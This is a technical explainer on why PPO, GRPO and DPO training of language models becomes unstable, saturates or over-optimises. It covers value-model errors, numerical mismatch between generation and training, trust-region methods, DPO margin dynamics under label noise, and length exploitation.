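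Every new batch resets the ratio to 1, so even a strict limit on each update would not limit the total drift. In the earlier example of repeated 1.2-fold increases, fifty updates multiply a token's probability by about 9,100, a log-ratio of 9.1.

Wang and colleagues proposed using the KL divergence instead of the probability ratio to decide when to intervene. They also proposed penalising further movement once the policy has gone too far, whereas PPO only stops encouraging it. These changes improved final performance and reduced the amount of data needed. The researchers also found that ordinary clipping contributed to stability, even though it doesn't strictly limit how far the policy moves.

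### Value-model errors and reward scale

The clipped objective takes the advantages as given, so errors in them pass straight into the gradient. PPO usually calculates advantages from the value model's predictions with a formula called generalised advantage estimation. Without discounting of later rewards, it is

A_t = δ_t + λ δ_(t+1) + λ² δ_(t+2) + …, where δ_t = r_t + V_(t+1) − V_t

Here V_t is the reward that the value model predicts just before the policy generates token t, and r_t is any reward given at that token. The reward model's score usually comes only at the last token. The setting λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the estimate relies on the value model.

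At λ = 1, the later predictions cancel, leaving the reward received minus V_t. This estimate is noisy, but an error in V_t does not bias the average gradient, because the prediction is the same whichever token comes next. A lower λ reduces the noise by relying more on later predictions, whose errors do cause bias. At λ = 0.95, the final score has a weight of only 0.6% in the estimate for a token 100 places earlier, so the gradient for early tokens in a long answer depends almost entirely on the value model's predictions.

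*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (2025) traces one failure to this dependence. "CoT" stands for chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer. Developers commonly initialise the value model from the reward model, although the two have different objectives. This mismatch inflated the advantages, most of all for early tokens, and the policy wrote shorter and shorter answers until it no longer produced long reasoning. The paper's method, VC-PPO, trains the value model against a fixed policy until its predictions settle, and only then starts PPO. It also uses λ = 1 to train the value model, so that the final reward reaches every position at full strength, and λ = 0.95 to calculate the policy's advantages. *VAPO* (2025) builds on VC-PPO and adopts both techniques.

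Zheng and colleagues saw a milder version of the problem in 2023. They got similar results whether they initialised the value model from the reward model or from the supervised model, with differences only early in training. Training the value model beforehand still made PPO more stable. Initialisation probably mattered less because their task was dialogue rather than long reasoning.

The scale of the rewards also affects stability. Larger rewards produce larger advantages and gradients, so a few extreme scores can dominate an update. Rescaling the rewards changes the relative strength of the KL penalty. If training divides rewards by their standard deviation of 4 but keeps β at 0.05, the penalty is as strong as β = 0.2 would be on the original scale. Two runs with the same β can behave quite differently if their rewards are scaled differently.

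Zheng and colleagues found that dividing rewards by a running standard deviation made little difference, but subtracting the batch average, dividing by the standard deviation and cutting off extreme values made training more stable. Looser cut-offs let the policy change more and reach higher rewards, but the higher rewards did not correspond to better answers in human evaluation. Some settings that looked stable showed the same upward trends as the failing runs, so the researchers expected them to collapse with longer training.

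Only a KL penalty or a bonus for varied output kept training stable for long, and the bonus was very sensitive to its settings. The KL penalty had a coefficient of 0.05. Anthropic had earlier used 0.001 and seen no significant effect, possibly because that penalty was 50 times weaker. The final recipe, PPO-max, combined the KL penalty with normalised and clipped rewards, a pretrained value model and several smaller measures, and ran stably for 10,000 steps. Because the original failure was at least partly reward exploitation, these experiments do not show how much of the improvement came from steadier optimisation.

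### Repeated passes over old answers

Generating answers requires a lot of compute, so PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch. Zheng and colleagues sampled answers in batches of 128 and updated on 32 at a time. After the first step, the remaining answers come from an earlier version of the policy. Large systems often generate new answers while training continues, which puts the answers further behind the current policy.

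The ratio ρ is meant to correct for the data having been sampled from an older policy. An exact correction would weight each whole answer by the product of its tokens' ratios, but these products can become extreme. If each of 1,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.01, the product is about 21,000, and a few such answers would dominate the gradient. PPO instead weights each token by its own ratio, which reduces noise but ignores the change in how likely the policy is to reach that point in the answer. The resulting gradient is accurate while the policy stays close to the old one, but becomes more biased as the policy moves away. During training, the share of clipped tokens grows over successive steps on the same batch, and the reward may begin to fluctuate.

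Zheng and colleagues tested an extreme case by using the reference policy as the old policy throughout training. They expected serious damage but saw only fluctuations late in the run. Adding a KL penalty made training steadier but reduced final performance. The damage may have been mild because the ratio no longer resets with each batch in this set-up, so clipping restrains total drift. The result is therefore a poor guide to the harm done by ordinary stale data.

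### When generation and training disagree

Data can be off-policy even before the first update. Most systems generate answers with software built for speed and calculate gradients with separate training software. Both load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders and round at different points, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The answers therefore come from a slightly different policy than the one being trained, which biases the gradient.

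Qi and colleagues blame BF16, the number format usually used for training. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.0078, compared with about 1.001 in FP16, another 16-bit format. FP16 cut the mismatch over whole answers roughly 24-fold. On the 1,460 solvable problems, a basic policy-gradient method in FP16 outperformed every correction tested in BF16. Accuracy reached 99% in FP16 and 95% with the only BF16 correction that did not collapse. In the runs that collapsed, the mismatch first grew until one program gave some tokens a probability near 1 and the other gave them a probability near 0.

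Changing the number format could affect training in other ways, so a more direct test is to remove only the mismatch. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) introduces VeXact, a generator that matches the training software's probabilities bit for bit. The first experiments used one gradient step per batch and no clipping, so stale data could not cause any failure. With a standard generator, a 30-billion-parameter model improved until step 280, after which its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255. With VeXact, the reward kept rising to 0.753. The final score on a separate mathematics test was 0.067 with the standard generator and 0.534 with VeXact.

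GRPO also failed with the standard generator, and how it failed depended on the source of the old probabilities in the denominator of ρ. When the training software recalculated them, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over 650 steps, partly recovered and later dropped to almost zero. The usual estimates of KL from the old policy barely moved during the first decline. With the probabilities that the generator recorded while producing the text, the reward fell to about 0.4 and stayed there. With VeXact, the reward stayed at around 0.93.

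Using recorded probabilities does not solve the problem because the gradient still improves the policy as the training software calculates it, and the generator's probabilities do not always change in the same way. In the first 10 steps of a small test, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction given their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

The mismatch is usually worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks the model selects, which then affects later layers. The standard remedy is to multiply each token's gradient by k, its probability in the training software divided by its probability in the generator. This removes the bias in the token's own probability, but rare large disagreements make the gradient very noisy. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026),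 in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, measured such disagreements in a mixture-of-experts model. Weighting by the exact k raised their upper bound on the gradient's error more than twentyfold.

Developers therefore often cap k, but a fixed cap mainly affects unlikely tokens. If the training software gives a token ten times the odds that the generator does, k is only 1.09 when the training software's probability is 99%, but 9.1 when it is 10%. Yu and colleagues tighten the cap as the token's probability rises, so that it treats equal disagreements in odds equally. Their method had the best average over five mathematics benchmarks on each of three mixture-of-experts models.

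A fixed cap on token weights does not seem to prevent collapse reliably on its own. In the FP16 paper, the cap delayed collapse slightly, but in later experiments by some of the same researchers, it made collapse happen sooner. A cap combined with a rule that discards answers with a large total mismatch closely tracked the VeXact run.

*Beyond Precision* (2026) links the growth of the mismatch to noisy gradients and the course of training, and disputes the view that it is a fixed numerical flaw. Lowering the learning rate when answers suddenly lengthened stabilised training and kept the mismatch down. Both explanations can be true, because rounding creates the initial gap and badly controlled updates can then enlarge it. Either higher numerical precision or smaller updates may therefore prevent a collapse.

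### Trust regions for language models

A trust region is the set of policies close enough to the old policy that an update's predicted improvement should be reliable. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) defines it by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over all possible next tokens. Total variation equals half the average of |ρ − 1| over tokens sampled from the old policy. PPO checks |ρ − 1| for a single sampled token, which is a very noisy estimate of that average.

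In their first example, raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 produces a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, though the probability rises by only about one percentage point. In their second, lowering a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 is a change of 19 points, but the ratio is 0.81, which clipping allows. If all other tokens keep their relative probabilities, the second change produces about 19 times as much KL divergence from the old policy as the first.

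Their alternative, divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), blocks an update when the sampled token's probability has already moved too far in absolute terms and the update would move it further. On the 1,460 problems, DPPO remained stable and reached nearly perfect accuracy, while methods without a trust region collapsed even with very small learning rates. DPPO has to measure the movement from the probabilities the generator recorded. When the researchers measured it from recalculated probabilities instead, a previously stable run collapsed.

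They then looked for the smallest restriction that would stabilise an unrestricted run. It was enough to block updates that punished a token after its probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. These updates never made up more than 0.5% of the total. When the threshold was raised to 0.8, the run collapsed. They suggest this may be because heavily punishing tokens the model considers likely damages what it has already learned.

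The theory behind trust regions offers little reassurance for long answers. For answers of up to T tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, one of their bounds allows the predicted improvement to be wrong by

2 · T · (T − 1) · D²

where D is the largest total variation at any token. With T = 1,000 and D = 0.001, the allowance is about 2, twice the whole range of the reward. The case for these methods therefore rests mainly on experiments.

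DPPO's block is all or nothing, and it does nothing to bring back a token that has gone too far. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, replace it with a gradual weight. Their method, divergence regularised policy optimisation (DRPO), multiplies the gradient of an update that moves a token away from its old probability by

1 − |π − π_old| / δ

Here π and π_old are the token's current and old probabilities, and δ is the permitted change. An update that moves the probability away from π_old has half its normal strength halfway to the limit and none at the limit, and its direction reverses beyond that. Updates that move the probability back toward π_old become stronger as the distance grows. The reversal resembles the 2019 proposal by Wang and colleagues, but uses absolute probability instead of KL. Applying the new weight only outside DPPO's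 limit worked about as well as applying it everywhere, so most of the gain seems to come from correcting tokens that have passed the limit.

Yao and colleagues compared the methods in six settings, with models of 1.5 to 35 billion parameters. Two of the settings used 8-bit arithmetic, which increases the mismatch. DRPO matched or exceeded the best accuracy of the other methods in all six. GRPO was generally unstable and often collapsed early with 8-bit arithmetic. Training without any trust region sometimes worked well, so a badly chosen trust region can be worse than none, but accuracy declined in three settings, in one case from 25% to 17%.

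The six settings used mathematics problems with rule-checked answers, so higher reward means more correct answers. DPPO was also tested on two models trained against a learned reward model, and the reward rose faster and further than with GRPO. The higher reward could mean better answers or more efficient exploitation of the reward model. One of the models achieved a length-controlled win rate of 80.9% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which supports the view that its answers improved, but the benchmark's judge is itself a language model.

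## Why does DPO improve quickly and then stop?

DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs without a value model, so it avoids the problems caused by inaccurate value estimates and outdated generated answers. Its usual problem is that it improves quickly and then slows, as Rafailov and colleagues' dialogue model did. The shape of the DPO loss explains much of this pattern.

### The gradient on one pair

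For a single pair with margin Δ, the DPO loss is −log σ(βΔ). Its slope with respect to the margin is

d(loss)/dΔ = −β · σ(−βΔ)

The slope is always negative, so gradient descent always tries to widen the margin. For the model's parameters, the full gradient is

∇loss = −β · σ(−βΔ) · [ ∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x) ]

Multiplying the margin Δ by β gives the difference in reward. The factor σ(−βΔ) is the probability, under the policy's implied rewards, that a person would choose the rejected answer. It equals one half at the start, when the policy and the reference policy are identical, and approaches zero as Δ grows in favor of the preferred answer. The bracket gives the direction to move the parameters to make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

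At β = 0.1, the first two factors shrink as follows:

| Margin Δ (nats) | 0 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied chance of the wrong choice, σ(−βΔ) | 50% | 27% | 12% | 0.7% |
| Size of the slope, β · σ(−βΔ) | 0.050 | 0.027 | 0.012 | 0.0007 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.313 | 0.127 | 0.007 |

At a margin of 50 nats, a pair's weight has fallen to about one seventy-fifth of its original value, which is saturation in the strict sense. Pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly keep a large weight (0.088 at a margin of −20), so they dominate the later part of training. They are not necessarily the most instructive pairs, since some may be mislabeled. Wang and colleagues found that the most heavily weighted pairs did not consistently influence the finished model's answers more than other pairs did. They regard the weight mainly as a guard against overfitting, because it reduces the influence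 of pairs that the policy has already learned.

The bracket can grow while the first two factors shrink. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) tracked σ(−βΔ) while training Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. It stayed high at first, then fell and levelled off, and its path depended strongly on β. In one of their DPO runs, however, the average size of the full gradient rose from about 30 in the first 83 steps to about 90 afterwards, while the average of σ(βΔ) · σ(−βΔ) fell only from 0.250 to 0.237. If every pair had the same margin, an average of 0.237 would put σ(−βΔ) at about 0.39, so this run was still far from saturated.

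### Why the first steps achieve so much

Every pair starts with a weight of one half, the most that a correctly ranked pair ever has. The pairs also stay the same throughout training, so successive steps can build on one another. Wang and colleagues measured how consistently they do so with a product of two gradients:

G = ∇(training loss) · ∇( −log π(final answers) )

If G is positive, a small step that lowers the training loss also makes the final answers (those the finished model gives) more likely. If G is near zero, the step barely changes how likely they are.

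The main experiments used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. The researchers trained it on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons labelled by AI, and collected its final answers to questions from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They calculated G every 1,000 steps for DPO and every 400 steps for PPO. G stayed positive for DPO, but for PPO it stayed near zero and was often slightly negative.

PPO's target changes because its training data depends on the current policy. Wang and colleagues found that reinforcing tokens with moderately positive advantages tended to move the model away from its final answers. Newly explored answers later replaced the ones that had earned those advantages. The growth of KL in Gao and colleagues' unpenalised runs suggested that the policy still moved in a fairly consistent direction, though the two studies used different models and measured different kinds of movement.

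A stable target helps explain DPO's fast start, but G does not measure speed or quality. The final answers are the ones the model gave at the end of the run, whether good or bad. The calculation also leaves out how the Adam optimiser rescales gradients, and the researchers filtered out some steps based on how the loss had changed.

DPO also does more than imitate the preferred answers. Wang and colleagues split its gradient into two parts, one that raises the probability of preferred answers and one that lowers the probability of rejected ones. At first, the preferred part moved the model towards its final answers, while the rejected part worked against this. The rejected part began to help from about step 3,500, and the preferred part worked against the movement after about step 5,500. Each part was still useful while it worked against the movement, since dropping the rejected answers for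 the first 3,000 steps, or the preferred answers after step 6,000, made performance worse or training unstable.

Pushing down rejected answers directly also gives DPO an advantage over supervised fine-tuning, which lowers them only by raising something else. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, compare the two in a simplified setting with only two possible answers. Let p be the probability of the rejected answer. With learning rate η, it falls at these rates:

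Supervised fine-tuning: 2η · p² · (1 − p)

DPO: 2η · β · σ(−βΔ) · p · (1 − p)

At the start of training with β = 0.1, DPO's rate is 0.05/p times that of supervised fine-tuning, where p is the probability of the rejected answer. If p is 0.1%, DPO is 50 times as fast at the same learning rate. Supervised fine-tuning would be faster if p were above 5%, but long answers rarely have probabilities anywhere near that.

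### How the margin grows

Xu and colleagues use the same two-answer setting to work out how the margin changes over time. They assume gradient flow, in which training takes infinitely many tiny steps using the whole dataset. With the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time, the margin obeys

dΔ/dt = β · σ(−βΔ) = β / ( 1 + e^(βΔ) )

Substituting u = e^(βΔ) gives du/dt = β² · u / (1 + u), and integrating gives

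u + log u = β² · t + constant

Eventually u is much larger than log u, so the margin is approximately

Δ ≈ (1/β) · log( β² · t )

With perfectly consistent labels, the margin keeps growing, but ever more slowly, because no finite margin makes the gradient exactly zero. At β = 0.1, starting from 0, the margin takes about 18 times as long to reach 50 nats as to reach 20, and about 2,600 times as long to reach 100. Late in training, each doubling of the training time adds about 7 nats.

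In the experiments, the margin kept growing. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with β = 0.1, and its margin reached 1,540 nats after 2,000 steps. The predicted curve explained 85% of the variation. In six other models from five families, the margin grew to between 204 and 629 nats.

The simple equation cannot explain margins this large. At β = 0.1, a pair with a margin of 1,540 nats has a slope of about 10⁻⁶⁸, so its own gradient cannot have widened the margin any further. The equation leaves out two influences that could have done so. Updates for other pairs change the same parameters, and Adam divides each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, which restores much of the lost step size if all the gradients shrink together. Xu and colleagues allow for both influences with one fitted constant, an effective value of β. They claim that the margin grows without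 limit, but do not claim to predict how fast it grows per training step.

Because all pairs share the same parameters, training on one pair can also reduce another's margin. Once the easy pairs are saturated, they have almost no gradient, so the updates come mostly from the hard pairs. If those updates work against an easy pair, its margin falls until its gradient is large enough to offset them.

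### Label noise and IPO

The margin has a finite limit if some labels are wrong. Suppose annotators' choices are flipped in a share ε of comparisons, and that training averages over correct and flipped labels. The equation becomes

dΔ/dt = (1 − ε) · β · σ(−βΔ) − ε · β · σ(βΔ)

The correct labels push the margin up and the flipped labels push it down. The two balance when σ(βΔ) = 1 − ε, which gives

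Δ = (1/β) · log( (1 − ε) / ε )

With β = 0.1 and 5% of labels flipped, the limit is 29 nats. The same formula gives the earlier result that a 73% preference corresponds to a margin of 1/β, because honest disagreement between annotators affects the loss in the same way as random errors. If each pair has only one label, however, the pair contains no evidence that the preference is uncertain, so the limit exists only to the extent that the model treats similar pairs alike instead of memorising each label.

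Xu and colleagues tested the formula by flipping labels in a dataset of 500 examples. They estimated the effective β as β/4.4 from the run with clean labels and used that value for the other runs.

| Share of labels flipped | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit from the formula at β = 0.1 (nats) | none | 29 | 22 | 14 |
| Limit with the fitted constant (nats) | none | 130 | 97 | 61 |
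| Measured final margin (nats) | 1,041 | 114 | 97 | 64 |

Noise reduced the margin sharply. The fitted formula comes close to the measured values, while the unadjusted formula underestimates them by a factor of about four. A change in training speed cannot explain this gap because it would not move the balance point. Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between pairs. The fitted constant was 1.9 instead of 4.4 on larger datasets, and nobody can yet predict it. With a different, length-normalised loss and artificially softened labels, the measured margins were 25 to 35 times the formula's limit. The figure of 29 nats therefore illustrates the mechanism but does not predict the margin of a real run.

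Identity preference optimisation (IPO) builds a limit into the loss itself. It replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one:

IPO loss = ( Δ − 1/(2τ) )²

In IPO, τ sets the target margin, 1/(2τ), which is 5 nats at τ = 0.1. The gradient pushes the margin up when it is below the target and down when it is above. In the two-answer setting, the distance from the target shrinks by a constant fraction in each unit of time. Flipping a fraction ε of the labels moves the target to (1 − 2ε)/(2τ), or 4.5 nats with 5% noise, without changing how quickly the margin approaches it. In DPO, the margin grows without limit when there is no label noise, and noise gives it a finite limit.

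In the main experiment, IPO's margin fluctuated around the predicted 5 nats. On three other datasets it ended near 0, 1.1 and 8.5, so it stayed bounded but did not always match the prediction. The bounded margin did not produce better answers. IPO scored slightly below DPO on IFEval, a test of instruction following, for all three models that Xu and colleagues compared.

### β also changes the size of each step

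In theory, a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference policy. But β also multiplies the gradient, so lowering β makes each step smaller. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, demonstrated this conflict by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a set of human comparisons. The main runs used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which, unlike Adam, does not rescale gradients.

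The size of the first gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%. The final KL from the reference policy fell from 0.83 nats per token at β = 0.002 to 0.54 at β = 0.01, consistent with the usual view that a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. But at much smaller values of β, the policy hardly moved.

Kruzhilov explains this with a threshold, here called g. Training on a pair effectively ends once its slope falls below g, because random variation between batches, a declining learning rate and the limited number of steps prevent further progress. Setting β · σ(−βΔ) equal to g gives the margin at which training stops:

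Δ_stop = (1/β) · log( β/g − 1 ), if β is greater than 2g

In these runs g was about 0.0006, which gives the following values:

| β | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.0028 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin at which training stops (nats) | 0 | 424 | 464 | 275 | 51 |

Kruzhilov calls the range below β = 2g (0.0012) the dead zone, because the slope there is already under the threshold at the start. As β increases above this range, the final margin rises steeply to a peak at about β = 4.6g, where the gain from a larger step balances the loss from earlier saturation. Beyond the peak, the loss outweighs the gain and the margin declines roughly as log(β/g)/β. A finer sweep of β produced this shape, although Kruzhilov estimated g from the same sweep. The calculated margins are upper limits for an idealised pair, and the measured averages were lower.

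Most DPO training uses Adam or its variant AdamW, which largely cancel this effect. Multiplying every gradient by β multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of Adam's update, so β cancels out unless the gradients are tiny. With AdamW on UltraFeedback, the policy stayed close to the reference at β = 10⁻⁶ but clearly learned at 10⁻³. Over the usual range of 0.01 to 0.2, Kruzhilov expects Adam to hide the effect on step size almost completely. The dead zone therefore mainly affects developers who use SGD or an extremely small β.

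### Why losses at different β are not comparable

Even with Adam, β's double role means that the DPO loss alone does not measure how far a policy has moved. The loss depends only on the product βΔ, so β must also be known. Suppose one policy has a margin of 10 nats at β = 0.1, and another has a margin of 200 nats at β = 0.001. Their losses are 0.31 and 0.60. The second policy has moved much further, but its higher loss could be misread as a sign that it has learned less. Every run starts at a loss of log 2, or 0.693, and with a very small β the loss can stay near that value while the policy changes substantially.

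Kruzhilov found the same problem in practice. Two SGD runs on UltraFeedback used β values of 0.01 and 0.02, with learning rates chosen so that β times the learning rate was the same. Their validation losses were nearly identical, but their KL divergences from the reference policy differed by a factor of about three, and their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. In a similar comparison on HelpSteer3, the KL divergences differed by a factor of about ten.

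A simple rescaling makes the losses easier to compare:

( DPO loss − log 2 ) / β

This has the same minimum as the original loss and starts at zero for every β. In the example above, it is −3.8 for the first policy and −95 for the second, correctly reflecting the second policy's much larger margin. Recording the margin itself serves the same purpose.

### Three meanings of saturation

People use "saturation" to mean that the gradient has almost vanished, that quality has stopped improving, or that the model can learn nothing more from the dataset. These often occur together, but one does not prove another.

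The length-normalised DPO runs in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* come closest to the first meaning. The runs trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 549 synthetic pairs for 180 steps, with an extra loss term that kept the preferred answers likely. The learning rate was constant, so a falling learning rate cannot explain the plateau. The table gives averages over eight runs at four successive checkpoints. The margins are already multiplied by β and averaged per token.

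| Checkpoint | First | Second | Third | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled margin with 4-bit weights | 1.1 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| σ(−scaled margin), 4-bit | 0.25 | 0.042 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| Scaled margin with 16-bit weights | 0.87 | 2.24 | 2.81 | 2.95 |
| KL with 16-bit weights (nats per token) | 0.022 | 0.057 | 0.083 | 0.082 |

Training used a compressed, 4-bit version of the base model. In that version, the margin kept growing between the last two checkpoints, even though a pair with the average margin had lost more than 98% of its initial weight by the third checkpoint. KL stopped rising over the same period, but the KL figures come from a 16-bit version of the model, in which the margin had almost stopped growing too. The results therefore show a plateau but are weak evidence that the margin can keep growing when KL does not.

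The KL figures cover only a fixed set of correct answers to one task, so the policy may have kept changing elsewhere. By the end of training, accuracy on a separate task of sorting queries into categories had fallen by 30 percentage points.

A flat quality curve can have causes other than a vanishing gradient. Wang and colleagues note that developers typically lower the learning rate during DPO training but not during PPO training, so part of DPO's slowdown may come from the falling learning rate. A larger margin may also leave measured quality unchanged. When Xu and colleagues varied the amount of label softening, the final margin ranged from 341 to 1,605 nats while accuracy stayed between 49% and 52%.

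Some evidence suggests that fading gradients limit quality. Qu and colleagues adjusted β during training to keep σ(−βΔ) near a chosen level. Compared with ordinary DPO, this raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 19.2% to 22.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 17.2% to 22.1% for Qwen3-8B. Changing β also changes the margin the loss favours, so the stronger gradient may not explain all of the improvement.

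Exhausted data is harder to recognise from the training curves. If the margin grows on the training pairs but not on held-out pairs, the model is probably memorising. In the length-normalised runs, the final scaled margin was 7.1 on the training pairs and 7.0 on held-out pairs, so memorisation was not the main cause of the margin's growth. The chosen and rejected responses in the synthetic pairs were easy to tell apart, though, and further training may just have exaggerated a distinction the model had already learned.

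The obvious remedy for exhausted data is to collect new comparisons. Gao and colleagues' reward models improved with new comparisons but not with repeated passes over old ones. DPO may well behave similarly because it uses the same kind of loss, although they did not test it. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.02 makes the slope of the loss eight times as large at a margin of 50 nats, but it does not add new preferences to the dataset.

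## Can a DPO model drift without a reward model to exploit?

A DPO model can drift without a reward model to exploit. The DPO loss depends only on how probable the preferred answer is relative to the rejected one, not on their combined probability. A policy can therefore fit every comparison in the dataset and still give most of its probability to answers that nobody has judged. A low loss or a vanishing gradient does not show that the policy has stayed near the reference policy, or that its answers are good.

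### What the loss leaves free

In the three-answer example, the reference policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 49% and 1%, and only A is a good answer. Suppose the dataset compares A with B but never includes C, and people prefer A 73% of the time. At β = 2, the loss is lowest when the margin is 0.5 nats, which makes A about 1.68 times as probable as B. Both of these policies meet that condition:

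| Policy | A | B | C | Average DPO loss | KL from reference (nats) | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C stays rare | 62.1% | 36.9% | 1.0% | 0.582 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| C takes over | 1.25% | 0.75% | 98.0% | 0.582 | 4.42 | 0.01 |

Multiplying the probabilities of A and B by the same factor changes neither the margin nor the DPO loss. The RLHF objective would penalize the second policy much more than the first, because it averages the KL penalty over each policy's own answers. At β = 2, the penalty is 0.06 points of reward for the first policy and 8.8 for the second.

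A comparison between C and either of the other answers would remove this freedom, since it would fix all the ratios between the three probabilities, which must sum to one. But preference datasets typically contain only two answers per prompt, out of a vast number of possible ones. The probabilities of the rest depend on how the model generalises.

### Quality rises and then falls

In their 2024 study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues measured how much harm this does in practice. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They compared DPO with IPO and SLiC, which uses the loss max(0, 1 − βΔ). GPT-4 judged each model's summaries of 256 held-out posts against the summaries in the dataset.

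With all three losses, quality rose and then fell as KL from the reference policy grew. Runs with a wide KL budget peaked after about a quarter of the first pass through the data, or roughly 23,000 comparisons. Their win rates then declined while KL kept rising. These runs trained on each pair at most once, so repetition cannot explain the decline.

The 1-billion-parameter model did worst, reaching much higher KL than the larger models at the same settings and losing quality almost immediately. IPO, which pulls the margin towards a fixed target, generally ended at a lower KL and over-optimised less. With IPO, the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no decline. SLiC behaved much like DPO, even though its gradient on a pair is zero once βΔ reaches 1. Switching off the gradient on pairs the policy has already learned is evidently not enough to prevent over-optimisation.

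The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to PPO also fit these runs, with GPT-4's win rate in place of the gold reward. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic in the square root of KL fit about as well. The result therefore supports a rise and fall in win rate, but not Gao's formula in particular. With 256 posts, sampling error alone is about 3 percentage points for each win rate, so small differences between neighbouring runs mean little. The overall pattern is more reliable because it recurs across losses and β values, and it also appeared when the researchers trained Gemma 2 2B on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons.

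A newer model shows the same decline over longer training. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries with DPO at β = 0.01. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8% of comparisons after one epoch, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

### Why the training curves miss it

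For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between a checkpoint's win rate and the usual training statistics, loss and accuracy at ranking the preferred answer first. IPO showed a weak relationship between accuracy and win rate, but it disappeared among models of the same size, because it arose only from larger models doing better on both.

Held-out pairs do not solve the problem, because the model did not write those answers either. Barla, Nevali and colleagues warn against using validation loss to decide when to stop training, because it is only a loose proxy for the quality of the answers that the model generates (*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, 2026). Kruzhilov's rescaled loss makes runs with different β easier to compare, but it also depends only on the margin, so it would be the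 same for both policies in the table above.

### Length without a reward model

DPO policies can also exploit the length bias that affected PPO. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work by Park and colleagues in which DPO answers grew longer throughout training, but their win rate eventually stopped improving. In DPO, the policy's own log-ratios to the reference policy serve as implicit rewards, in place of a separate model's scores. If preferred answers in the dataset tend to be longer, the policy can learn to reward length itself.

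To see how far length determined these implicit rewards, Rafailov and colleagues generated answers from each trained model and fitted the following relationship:

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = c · (length of y) + error

Length explained much more of the variation for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger ones, and it also explained more in runs with a small KL budget. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity or a small KL budget relies more on simple features. A model can therefore exploit length even when its KL divergence is low.

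They also tested a length-corrected version of DPO on the 2.8-billion-parameter model. Its length-adjusted win rates were higher, but quality still rose and then fell, and the correction may even have made over-optimisation worse. The correction addresses only length, and DPO can exaggerate other features too.

### Contradictory labels and unseen answers

Rafailov and colleagues attribute over-optimisation in DPO to a loss that constrains the policy too little. Each comparison restricts only one difference between two log-ratios, while the policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to every prompt. Infinitely many policies can therefore minimise the loss, including some that favour answers outside the dataset.

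Their smallest example has three possible answers, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and two contradictory labels. One label prefers y₁ to y₂, and the other prefers y₂ to y₁. Together they give the loss

−log σ(βΔ) − log σ(−βΔ)

which is lowest at Δ = 0. If the reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ equal probability, any policy that does the same minimises the loss. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) qualify, and so do (0, 0, 1), where the policy always gives an answer that no annotator has seen. Strictly, the ratio of two zeros is undefined, but (0.001, 0.001, 0.998) has exactly the same loss as (0.5, 0.5, 0), and so does any policy closer to the extreme.

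The example uses contradictory labels for convenience. With a single consistent label, the probabilities of y₁ and y₂ can still shrink together without affecting the loss, as long as the margin stays fixed.

The researchers also trained a small recurrent network to choose paths through a tree, a simplified version of choosing one token after another. It learned from three demonstrations and one comparison. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to paths outside the training data. Repeated DPO runs gave noisy results, as one would expect if the loss does not determine where the probability goes.

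Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, give an example without contradictory labels. The reference policy gives y₁ and y₂ a probability of 0.5 each and never gives y₃. The dataset contains one comparison, in which y₁ beats y₂, so the loss is

log( 1 + ( π(y₂) / π(y₁) )^β )

The DPO loss reaches zero when y₂ has no probability, regardless of how the rest is divided between y₁ and y₃. DPO can therefore produce the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9), which puts 90% of its probability on y₃, an answer that is not in the dataset and that the reference policy never gives.

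An optimiser that maximises reward minus a KL penalty cannot reach this policy. The optimal probability of each answer is proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β), which is zero for y₃ at any finite reward because π_ref(y₃) = 0. Giving y₃ any probability would make the KL divergence infinite.

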